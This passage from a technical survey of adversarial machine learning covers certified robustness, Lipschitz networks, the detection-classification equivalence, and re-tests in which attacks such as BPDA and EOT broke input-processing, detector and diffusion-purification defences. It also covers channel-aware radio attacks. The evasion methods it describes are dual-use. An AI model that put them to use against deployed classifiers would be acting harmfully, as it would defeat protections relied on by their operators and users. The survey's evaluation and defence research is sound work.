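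A large margin does not protect a network unless its Lipschitz constant, L, is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same small image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to remove it. The network with a constrained L had a certified radius of 0.24, which means that no change shorter than 0.24 could alter its classification of the image.

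Smoothing relies on the same principle. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, the share of votes for each class can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the underlying classifier. The defender gets this Lipschitz limit by averaging over many model runs instead of restricting the network.

These restrictions no longer keep the networks small. Hu and colleagues trained constrained networks with one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had 32 million or fewer. They did so partly by replacing convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, remain a problem because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

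A program that applies a correct proof can also contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for one certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method for estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes every certified radius too large.

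### Formal verification

Formal verification, which examines a finished network, is difficult because of the activation functions. A ReLU, the most common activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Once every ReLU is fixed to one of these cases, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But if 30 ReLUs could fall into either case within the attacker's budget, there are about a billion combinations. A complete verifier uses an optimisation solver to search them, discarding as many as it can at once, and either proves that the network's answer is stable or produces an adversarial example.

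This problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers avoid solving it exactly by enclosing all possible outputs in a larger but simpler region. If every output in that region gives the same answer, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", which may mean that the network is vulnerable or just that the region was too large.

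Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had verified a network with more than about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still described verification as typically limited to smaller models with known architectures. Smoothing has no comparable limit because it needs only the model's outputs.

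### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table compares smoothing and Lipschitz networks on ImageNet.

| Method | Source | Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Model runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Zargarbashi and colleagues | 0.14 | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| Lipschitz network | Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% | 1 |
| Smoothing (2019) | Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 37% | 100,100 |
| Lipschitz network | Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 22.4% | 1 |

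Smoothing is about 15 percentage points ahead at each radius, even though one of its results is seven years old. The comparison is rough, since the underlying networks differ and Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 pictures. Still, the defender has to choose between certifying more pictures and answering in a single run. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* describes provable defences as often impractical because of the computation they need. That is fair for smoothing and verification, but a Lipschitz network needs little extra computation once it is in service.

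Networks with proven guarantees do lose accuracy. Hu and colleagues' best network for the smaller radius correctly classified 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and their best for the larger radius 41.0%. The 68 undefended networks tested in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* averaged 75.8%.

The radii are also small. A radius of 0.14 (36/255) allows an attacker to change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 150,528 values in a photograph by less than a tenth of a step each. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, Hu and colleagues reached 81.7% certified accuracy at this radius and 92.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures. At a radius of 0.42, certified accuracy fell to 55.8%.

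### Detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a defence that can reject suspicious inputs can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as one that must classify every input.

Take a detector that is robust at distance ε. It classifies the original input correctly, and for every altered version within ε it either gives the right label or rejects. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

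1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of the altered one for any that it accepts, and return the label of that input.

The search must succeed, because the original input lies within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance. A similar construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, though it loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

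Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any in existence, and stronger attacks later defeated many of these detectors. Results for certified defences fit the theorem much better. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and one detector had 37% at twice that budget, 8/255.

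The theorem doesn't rule out these claims, because the search in the second step is intractable for a neural network, so a fast detector could exist where no fast classifier does. Tramèr argues against this on the empirical grounds that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that a shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation does. The proof also requires a true measure of distance, so it does not cover adversarial patches, whose size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed. Even where the proof applies, a detector that covers twice the budget is useful to anyone who can tolerate rejecting inputs.

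### Accuracy, robustness and data

Theorems about what any classifier can achieve carry over to detectors through the same equivalence. Tramèr applies the equivalence to a result by Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that on certain tasks any classifier with high enough ordinary accuracy must have low robust accuracy.

Suppose each input has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.05 towards the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 identifies the label almost perfectly. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can reverse the shift in every weak feature while hardly affecting the strong one.

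A classifier that relies only on the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better, it has to follow the weak features when they indicate a different class from the strong one. Suppose it reaches 99%. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of ordinary inputs, so the classifier can get at most a fifth of those wrong. After the attack, the other 95% look exactly like inputs of the opposite class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier mislabels at least four-fifths of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

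This conflict comes from the task, and other tasks may not have it. If inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each altered input the label of the nearest natural one makes no mistakes on changes of at most ε. Tramèr notes that researchers generally assume pictures can be classified robustly, since people can do it. The accuracy that real networks lose in adversarial training may therefore come from the training method or a lack of data, and the theorem alone isn't enough to determine which.

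Schmidt and colleagues proved, again for an artificial task, that robustness can require more data than ordinary accuracy does, regardless of computing power. The task is to tell apart two clouds of Gaussian noise with different centres. In one example, each input has 10,000 values, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and each value of a class's centre is +1 or −1, with the signs reversed for the other class. A linear classifier that uses the values of a single labelled example as its weights is right about more than 99.9% of ordinary inputs, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel. An attacker who moves each value by 0.3 in the worst direction prevents the cancelling, and accuracy falls to about 20%. If the weights are instead the average of ten examples, accuracy under the same attack is close to 100%. The theorem covers all learners, not just this simple one.

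Real networks show something similar. Tramèr cites Schmidt and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the failures occur on new images. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set of a Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 raises certified accuracy by about 5%, but repeated doubling soon requires a very large dataset.

### Proofs that count computing power

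All these theorems allow an attacker unlimited computing time, which no real attacker has. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, describes earlier work showing that this difference can matter. Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to build classifiers that withstand every efficient attacker on tasks where an unlimited attacker would always win, so the defence depends entirely on the attacker's limited computing time. Bubeck and colleagues showed that computing limits can also hinder the defender, because for some tasks a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it.

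Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any inputs that are hard to distinguish from natural ones, with no perturbation budget. Both sides are limited in the size of the circuits they can use, a measure of computation. They proved that every learnable classification task has a single attack of size about S that fools every defender smaller than about √S, a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker smaller than about √S, or both. If S is a trillion operations, then ignoring constants, the winning side would beat every opponent with fewer than a million.

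An artificial task shows how one attack can fool every defender who can't break encryption. Each natural input consists of a public encryption key, a visible bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted, but a classifier learns to read the visible one. The attacker encrypts a random bit and displays a second random bit, chosen independently. The defender can't detect the attack and is wrong half the time.

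The general theorem doesn't show which side wins in a practical task such as recognising road signs, and its guarantees are loose. With one choice of constants, the universal attack is only guaranteed to cause errors on 21% of inputs. The alternative defence may be wrong on 54% of the attacker's inputs, or may flag them at a rate only 0.1 percentage points different from the normal rate.

The result changes for generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, including encryption that permits calculations on encrypted data, Gluch and colleagues constructed a task for which no universal attack exists and no fixed model withstands attack. Each correct answer must extend a long calculation by many steps. The attacker encrypts a model's answers and feeds them back to it until its training no longer suffices. The model can't determine how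 far the calculation has gone. A defender who computes further after receiving the question can supply the missing steps.

This result proves that extra computation at answer time can increase robustness, which Tramèr knew of no way to achieve. However, the proof concerns a task built for the purpose, and practical attempts have been less successful. Gluch and colleagues cite tests by Croce and colleagues in which defences that adapt to each input needed more computation than fixed ones, and none was more robust.

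## White-box tests of input processing

Most input-level defences have not been proven to work, so the evidence for them comes from tests. In a white-box test, the attacker knows both the model and the processing step. If the step is random, the attacker knows the possible choices but not which one the defence will make.

### How the processing works

An adversarial perturbation is small and precisely arranged, so a defender can hope to spoil it without spoiling the picture. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five ways of doing this on ImageNet:

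- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, here eight instead of 256. A change too small to carry a value over a rounding threshold disappears.
- JPEG compression describes each small block of the picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily.
- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random pieces of the picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the model's answers, which changes the position and scale of the perturbation.
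- Total variation minimization discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. It looks for the image with the least total difference between neighbouring pixels that still roughly matches the pixels it kept. Speckled perturbations increase that total, so the rebuilt image tends to lose them.
- Image quilting replaces each patch of 5 by 5 pixels with a similar one from a database of a million patches cut from clean pictures. No pixel that the attacker touched remains.

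Guo and colleagues reported that their best defences stopped 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. The gray-box attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformation, and the black-box attacker had built the attack on a network trained on ordinary pictures. Neither figure covers an attacker who knows about the transformation. Guo and colleagues expected such an attacker to struggle, because quilting and total variation minimization are random and have no usable gradient. The defences reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 76% to between 65% and 70%.

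Detectors check a picture for signs of tampering without changing it. Some use a second network trained to tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. Others check whether the classifier changes its answer when the defender blurs a copy of the picture or adds noise to it.

### Getting a gradient through a step that has none

Suppose a defender rounds every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth, so that 0.519, 0.52 and 0.521 all become 0.5. Since a tiny change to the input doesn't change the output, the gradient through the rounding step is zero. PGD moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, so it leaves every value unchanged, and a tester could easily conclude that the model is robust.

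Yet rounding does not remove the adversarial examples. A value of 0.52 rounds to 0.5, but adding 8/255 gives about 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, so a change of 0.031 becomes one of 0.1. The linear classifier from earlier has 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.01. If the input values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, the attacker can push about 31.4% of them across a threshold, and each of those moves by 0.1. The score shifts by 0.314 × 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.96, the same as without rounding. A picture that scored 0.5 for "cat" still drops to −0.46.

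The attacker only needs to know which way to push. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way to find out, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the real rounding step g and the classifier f, then calculates the gradient as if g had passed its input through unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

This works because g(x) is close to x, which is what a defender wants from a cleaning step. In the linear example the attacker could have ignored the rounding, since a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, so the attacker needs the gradient at g(x), the point the network receives. Attacks that also skipped the cleaning step on the forward run either failed completely or worked many times less well. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong,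 so the attack often needs more iterations.

The stand-in can be any smooth function that resembles the real step. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. Replacing its sudden jumps with ramps on the backward pass cut robust accuracy from a reported 50% to zero.

### Averaging over random choices

A random defence has a different gradient each time it runs. An attacker who uses one of them may learn how to beat a random choice that never comes up again. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n random draws t₁, …, tₙ at every step of the attack:

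gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

For example, suppose the average gradient for one colour value is +1 and single draws have a standard deviation of 5. One draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. An average of 40 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.8 and the right sign about 90% of the time.

Xie and colleagues overestimated how much protection their random resizing gave. Their defence enlarged a picture 299 pixels wide to a random size of up to 330 and placed it at random on a blank square of 331, which gives 12,528 combinations. In their tests, attacks on a few fixed combinations left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". But an attacker can use a random sample of the combinations instead of trying them all. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted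 as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

### Three rounds of re-tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They tested each detector against three attackers: one who didn't know about it, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it was trained but not its learned parameters. They measured how much more the attacker had to alter an image to fool both the classifier and the detector than to fool the classifier alone.

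Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than reported even against an attacker unaware of them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, which read the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another relied on a statistical difference that arose because the border pixels of MNIST pictures are nearly always black and the attacks had made them slightly lighter. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10.

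The main difficulty for an attacker who knows about a detector is fooling the detector and the classifier at the same time. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one network, with an extra "adversarial" class that scored highest exactly when the detector flagged the input. An ordinary attack on the merged network then treated that class as one more wrong answer to avoid. Against two detectors that used a trained network to spot adversarial digits, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%.

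One detector did noticeably better. It switched off random neurons, ran the classifier 30 times and measured how much the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs from the first attack designed to evade it. A second attack, which averaged the loss over several random versions of the network, succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this attack needed a perturbation about five times as large, but people still couldn't see it.

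In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left the attacker with a missing, random or numerically useless gradient. Of these seven, six transformed, purified or screened inputs, and the other randomised the network. The paper's new attacks broke one of the seven partly and the rest completely. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

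A tester can often spot the problem without a new attack. A white-box attacker has more information than a black-box one, so something is wrong if the black-box attack works better. For a version of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Two other warning signs are accuracy that stays above zero when the perturbation size is unlimited, and a random search that finds adversarial examples the gradient attack missed.

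By 2020, nearly everyone who published a new defence also tested it with their own adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences before they knew how their attacks would perform, and defeated all of them with existing techniques. The original testers had mostly used the right tools badly, for instance by averaging several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradient at each step.

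| Defence | What it does to the input | Re-test | Claimed result | After re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting and total variation minimization | Rebuilds the picture from patches or from half its pixels | 2018 | Over 60% accuracy | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes size and position | 2018 | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards one that a generative model finds more likely | 2018 | 46% accuracy | 9% |
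| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and estimates them from the rest | 2020 | 35% accuracy | 15% |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the picture with random others and averages the answers | 2020 | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects pictures whose scores shift too much under noise | 2020 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

The rows use different datasets and budgets, so only the change within each row means much. Accuracy under attack was 43.9% with Mixup Inference and 42.5% without it, so the blending added almost nothing to the robustness the classifier had gained in training. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's cleaning step and attacked the bare classifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and rebuilt pictures had apparently made the classifier itself slightly robust, which is a benefit of data augmentation rather than input processing.

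The noise-based detector failed because its designers had based it on how existing attacks behaved. Some attacks stop just over the boundary between two classes, where noise easily reverses the answer. Others continue until the model is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both patterns by taking an ordinary picture from another class and altering the input until the model gave it the same scores as that picture. Only 17% of these attacks set off the detector, and adding EOT reduced that to zero.

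Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only if the step it approximates is already nearly differentiable. One detector counted how many attack steps it took to change the model's answer, and its designers had attacked it with BPDA, with poor results. Tramèr and colleagues did not use gradients for that part. They made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the straight line back to the original picture for a point that passed all the checks. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and in two cases it only weakened a defence that a hand-made attack broke completely.

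Combining weak defences does not make a model secure. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on the separate steps of feature squeezing, on the detector that combines them, and on a group of other detectors. All the attacks succeeded with small changes to the input, and the combined defences were little harder to defeat than their components.

### Why such different transformations fail together

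Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, offer an explanation. They treat every input transformation as a lossy channel C, which receives a picture x and delivers a degraded version C(x). (This "channel" is a model of the processing step, so the defence still belongs to the input layer.) The channel's distortion is the average Euclidean distance between what goes in and what comes out:

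δ = E[ ‖C(x) − x‖₂ ]

They compared colour-depth reduction, two kinds of compression and several kinds of random noise against attackers unaware of any defence. The attacks had reduced accuracy to zero. Each transformation restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, where the models scored 93.6% and 76.1% on undisturbed images. All the transformations worked best at about the same distortion, whether they discarded fine detail or added noise.

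This seems to happen because an attack that minimises its change stops just inside the wrong class, where the model's answer is unstable. Nearly any disturbance can return such an input to its original class, while an ordinary picture stays in its class. A defender therefore wants a disturbance large enough to outweigh the attacker's change but small enough to leave the picture recognisable.

An attacker can exploit this by moving the image further into the wrong class, because any disturbance strong enough to undo the attack then ruins ordinary pictures as well. The attacker doesn't need to know which transformation is in use. Dziedzic and Krishnan designed an attack against one strong type of random noise and also tried it on other defences. With a single adaptive step, the attack reduced accuracy to 3% and 25% under two forms of compression, 23% under colour-depth reduction, 39% under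 uniform noise and 47% under the noise it was designed against. With no limit on adaptive steps, it reduced accuracy to zero. An attack designed against the weaker form of compression transferred poorly, leaving about 80% accuracy under every other defence.

Keeping the transformation secret does little to hinder an attacker beyond forcing a larger perturbation, and even that effect can disappear once the attacker knows the details. Carlini and Wagner found that simple blurring forced an unaware attacker to use a perturbation about three times as large. An attacker who treated the blur as another layer of the network needed no larger a perturbation than without the blur.

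### Purification with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification is the most serious attempt to escape this pattern. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean inputs, in a method they named DiffPure. It first mixes the suspect picture xₐ with fresh Gaussian noise z:

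x(t) = √α(t) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t)) · z

The time t sets the mixture, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. The model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With typical settings, the noise at t = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a colour scale from −1 to 1, which is about five times the largest change an attacker can make under a budget of 8/255.

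Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures steadily closer together. The noise also erases the pictures' content, so t can't be too large, and they settled on 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Their proof gives no certified radius at that noise level.

The first reported result was a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under a budget of 8/255, about five points above the best adversarially trained model of the same size without extra data. Unlike earlier work on purification, the test used the gradient of the whole defence. Ordinary backpropagation would have taken too much memory because it stores the result of every denoising step. The test instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, without storing those results.

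The adjoint method is exact in theory, but it depends on a numerical solver whose errors can spoil the gradient. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead calculated an ordinary gradient through a shortened chain, which removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps rather than many small ones, and used it to attack the full chain. The same PGD attack with EOT left 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the shortened chain's gradient. The choice of attack also mattered, as AutoAttack left 63.60% accuracy even with the shortened chain's gradient.

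A year later, *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, reported a stronger attack on DiffPure using the full gradient.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | not reported | 45.83% |

Lee and Kim's attack reduced the accuracy of other purifiers by more. GDMP fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which uses no diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero. On ImageNet, DiffPure lost only about two points, from 40.93% to 38.71%. This small drop is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the ImageNet attack ran for 20 steps instead of 200.

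BPDA had overstated the robustness of all these methods. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, far more than under the attack with a proper gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA treats the defence as a step that does nothing. That is nearly true of JPEG compression and simple filters, which barely change the picture, but it gives the wrong gradient for a diffusion purifier, which substantially changes even clean pictures. The paper also indicates that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and more often smooth the perturbation into something weaker.

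Reports from 2025 and 2026 largely accept the lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the finding that earlier work overestimated the gains. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, attributes AutoAttack's overestimates to obfuscated gradients and notes that PGD with EOT is a more effective test. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, for comparison with adversarial training, so its scores may be too high. Purification remains useful against attacks that ignore the purifier. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), DiffPure substantially restored an ImageNet classifier's accuracy under such attacks.

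Diffusion purification has therefore kept more accuracy under attack than quilting or random resizing, which fell to zero. An undefended classifier also falls to zero under this perturbation budget, so 46% is a real gain, although adversarial training does better on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack. The 46% could still fall, since each improvement in the attack's gradients has lowered it so far.

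### What randomness and long chains cost the attacker

*DiffAttack* (2023) identifies three obstacles that had stopped earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers: gradients that vanish or explode over the long chain of denoising steps, the memory needed to calculate those gradients, and the randomness of the purification process.

Randomness in a defence multiplies the number of gradients an attacker needs, because the attacker averages over random draws. Averaging over 20 draws at each of 200 PGD steps, as Lee and Kim did, takes 4,000 gradients instead of 200, and the 40 draws used against ME-Net would take 8,000. A long denoising chain increases the compute needed for each gradient. With 100 denoising steps, 4,000 gradients require backpropagating through 400,000 runs of the denoising network. Shortening the chain to five steps cuts that to 20,000.

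Memory was a harder limit at first. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. According to *AMRM-Pure*, recent tests avoid this limit with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the others as needed. For a chain of 100 steps, storing every tenth result and recalculating the rest one stretch at a time reduces the number of results held in memory from 100 to about 20, but adds roughly one more run through the chain.

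*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack on a diffusion purifier that used two A100 graphics cards for two days on 64 correctly classified pictures. That is 96 GPU-hours, or 1.5 per picture. After 100 steps, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 pictures. This estimate is rough because the purifier's randomness can cause mistakes on pictures that the model normally gets right. A less successful approach, which trained a separate network to imitate the purifier for BPDA, used about 2,000 GPU-hours.

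The defender can't make these attacks require much more computation without also slowing the defence for honest users. If calculating a gradient takes about three times as much computation as running the defence, 4,000 gradients take as much as 12,000 protected answers. Making the chain ten times as long multiplies the work by ten for both the attack and every honest query, so the ratio stays at 12,000. Lengthening a password, by contrast, raises the ratio of the attacker's work to the user's. Nie and colleagues already describe their purifier as too slow for real-time use. The attacker can also use the five-step shortcut to reduce the ratio to about 600.

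Attacking a random, multi-step defence will therefore continue to take more computing time per picture than attacking an undefended classifier, but the difference will shrink as hardware and shortcuts improve. At 1.5 GPU-hours per picture, the defence may deter someone who wants to alter millions of pictures, but it will hardly deter someone who needs only one. Inventing the attack takes more effort than running it, but only the first attacker has to do that work.

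Attacks that need a lot of computing also make the defence harder to assess. Like DiffPure, *NADD* (2026), another new purifier, reports adaptive tests on only 512 pictures because the tests take so much computing. At an accuracy near 46%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is as large as many of the improvements that new purifiers report. To save computing, testers may also average too few random draws, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

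## Experiments on sound and radio channels

In the white-box tests of input processing, the attacker could set every input value directly. An attacker who plays a sound near a phone or transmits to a radio has less control, because the air, the equipment and perhaps a codec (a program that compresses a signal and later rebuilds it) change the perturbation before it reaches the model.

### What a channel does to a perturbation

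If a transmitter sends a signal x while an attacker sends a perturbation δ, a radio receiver gets

r = H₁x + H₂δ + n

where H₁ and H₂ describe the two paths and n is noise. Each path multiplies every value in the signal by a gain, which can weaken the value or reverse its sign. (Radio engineers use complex numbers for gains, because a path can also delay a wave by part of a cycle.) An attacker who writes straight into a file has a gain of 1 everywhere and no noise.

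An adversarial perturbation consists of many small changes that all move the model's score in the same direction, so a channel can make the attack fail without weakening the perturbation much. Suppose the score is the sum of two input values and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 1. Without a channel, the best attack changes each value by 0.71 and moves the score 1.41 toward the wrong answer. If the channel's gains are −1 and 0.1, the same attack moves the score by −0.71 + 0.07, or −0.64, which makes the model more confident of the right answer.

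In a room, the microphone also picks up echoes, so each moment of the perturbation overlaps with delayed copies of earlier moments. Background noise drowns out the faintest parts, and loudspeakers and microphones lose some frequencies. Many speech recognisers also cut sound into short windows, and the attacker doesn't know where in the perturbation the cuts will fall.

The defender can choose the codec, the filters, the receiver design and the position of microphones and antennas. Fading, echoes and background noise depend mostly on the surroundings. They may stop an attack, but a defender can't rely on them because the attacker may move closer or wait for a quiet moment.

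### Radio attacks that allow for fading

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated attacks on a network that identifies which of 11 types of modulation a signal uses to encode data in a radio wave. The attacker's path had random fading and the losses typical of mobile radio in a city, and the signal was ten times as strong as the noise. They also measured the attacker's power relative to the noise, so a perturbation at 0 dB is as strong as the noise. Its power is a tenth of the signal's at 0 dB and a hundredth at −10 dB.

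At low power, an attack that ignored the channel barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it in two ways. Dividing each value by its gain makes the perturbation arrive undistorted, but puts most of the power into the values that the channel weakens most. Multiplying each value by its gain (or by the complex conjugate, if the gain is complex) corrects the signs and puts most of the power where the channel is strongest. With gains of −1 and 0.1, dividing moves the score by only 0.20, while multiplying moves it by 1.00. Multiplying also worked better in the simulations and reduced the classifier's accuracy significantly.

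The strongest of these attackers knew the classifier, the channel and the incoming signal, and transmitted in perfect synchrony with that signal. Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. A single perturbation computed from 40 earlier signals, with exact knowledge of the channel, beat attacks based only on the channel's statistics. Attackers without the classifier's weights had to use a substitute network. When the substitute had the same architecture as the classifier, the attack worked about as well as one based only on the channel's statistics. When the substitute had one extra layer, the attack was about as weak at high power as one that ignored the channel.

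A perturbation computed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. Kim and colleagues therefore added together the gradients for the two receivers, each corrected for its own channel, and computed one perturbation from the sum. Broadcasting it could fool both receivers, and it worked better at every power level than a blend of two separately designed perturbations. A defender who compares answers from receivers at different sites therefore makes the attacker learn the channel to each one and share one power budget among them. The test used only two receivers, so it is hard to say how quickly the attack becomes more difficult as receivers are added.

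Measuring a radio path is often routine. Wi-Fi packets contain a known training sequence, and a device can estimate the path by comparing the sequence it receives with the original. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes a system designed to stop outsiders from inferring people's movements from Wi-Fi signals. It uses programmable radios to estimate the path, compute a perturbation and transmit an altered training sequence in real time. Each perturbation takes about 220,000 arithmetic operations, so a modern processor can easily compute 50 a second. With the perturbation at about 40% of the signal's power, 99.7% of packets still got through, so someone monitoring only packet losses would have noticed very little.

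The attacker has to keep measuring the channel, however. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026), which proposes an attack using several transmitters, notes that fading on the attacker's path can greatly weaken a perturbation and that the path changes rapidly when the target moves. Transmitting can also expose the attacker. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) notes that a receiver can estimate a jammer's channel, and that this channel limits which perturbations the jammer can deliver. The paper's experiments add perturbations directly at the antennas, so they show a weakness in the receiver but don't demonstrate a practical attack.

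A bad channel can also make a weak attack look strong. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) therefore separates the errors the attack causes from those the channel would have caused anyway. Its black-box attack remained effective under many simulated conditions, but fading, timing errors and distance affected its strength.

### Defences built into the transmission

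Attackers can also target semantic communication, in which neural networks transmit meaning. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* describes semantic jamming, in which an attacker with limited power and bandwidth shapes interference to change what the receiver understands. Packets may still decode correctly, so error counts and checksums do not reveal the attack. Another attack degrades the meaning gradually, never enough to trigger a retransmission.

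The survey describes several kinds of defence at the channel. One is a form of adversarial training that includes the channel. It trains the sender's and receiver's networks on simulated channels that combine random fading with the worst interference an attacker of limited power could add. Another trains the receiver against a learned jammer, or lets it adapt its decoding to interference.

The remaining kind of defence changes the transmission itself by giving important content more power or redundancy. Suppose a system spreads 10 units of power evenly over ten features, two of which decide the meaning. If it instead gives those two 3 units each, it has 0.5 left for each of the other eight. An attacker then needs three times the power to distort a key feature to the same relative degree, and the defender uses no more power in total, but the other features become easier to disturb.

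Most tests of these defences use plain random noise or fading with a single antenna. They leave out crowded networks, where an attacker could exploit protocols and scheduling. According to the survey, a system robust to random noise may still fail against structured interference.

### Attacks played through a loudspeaker

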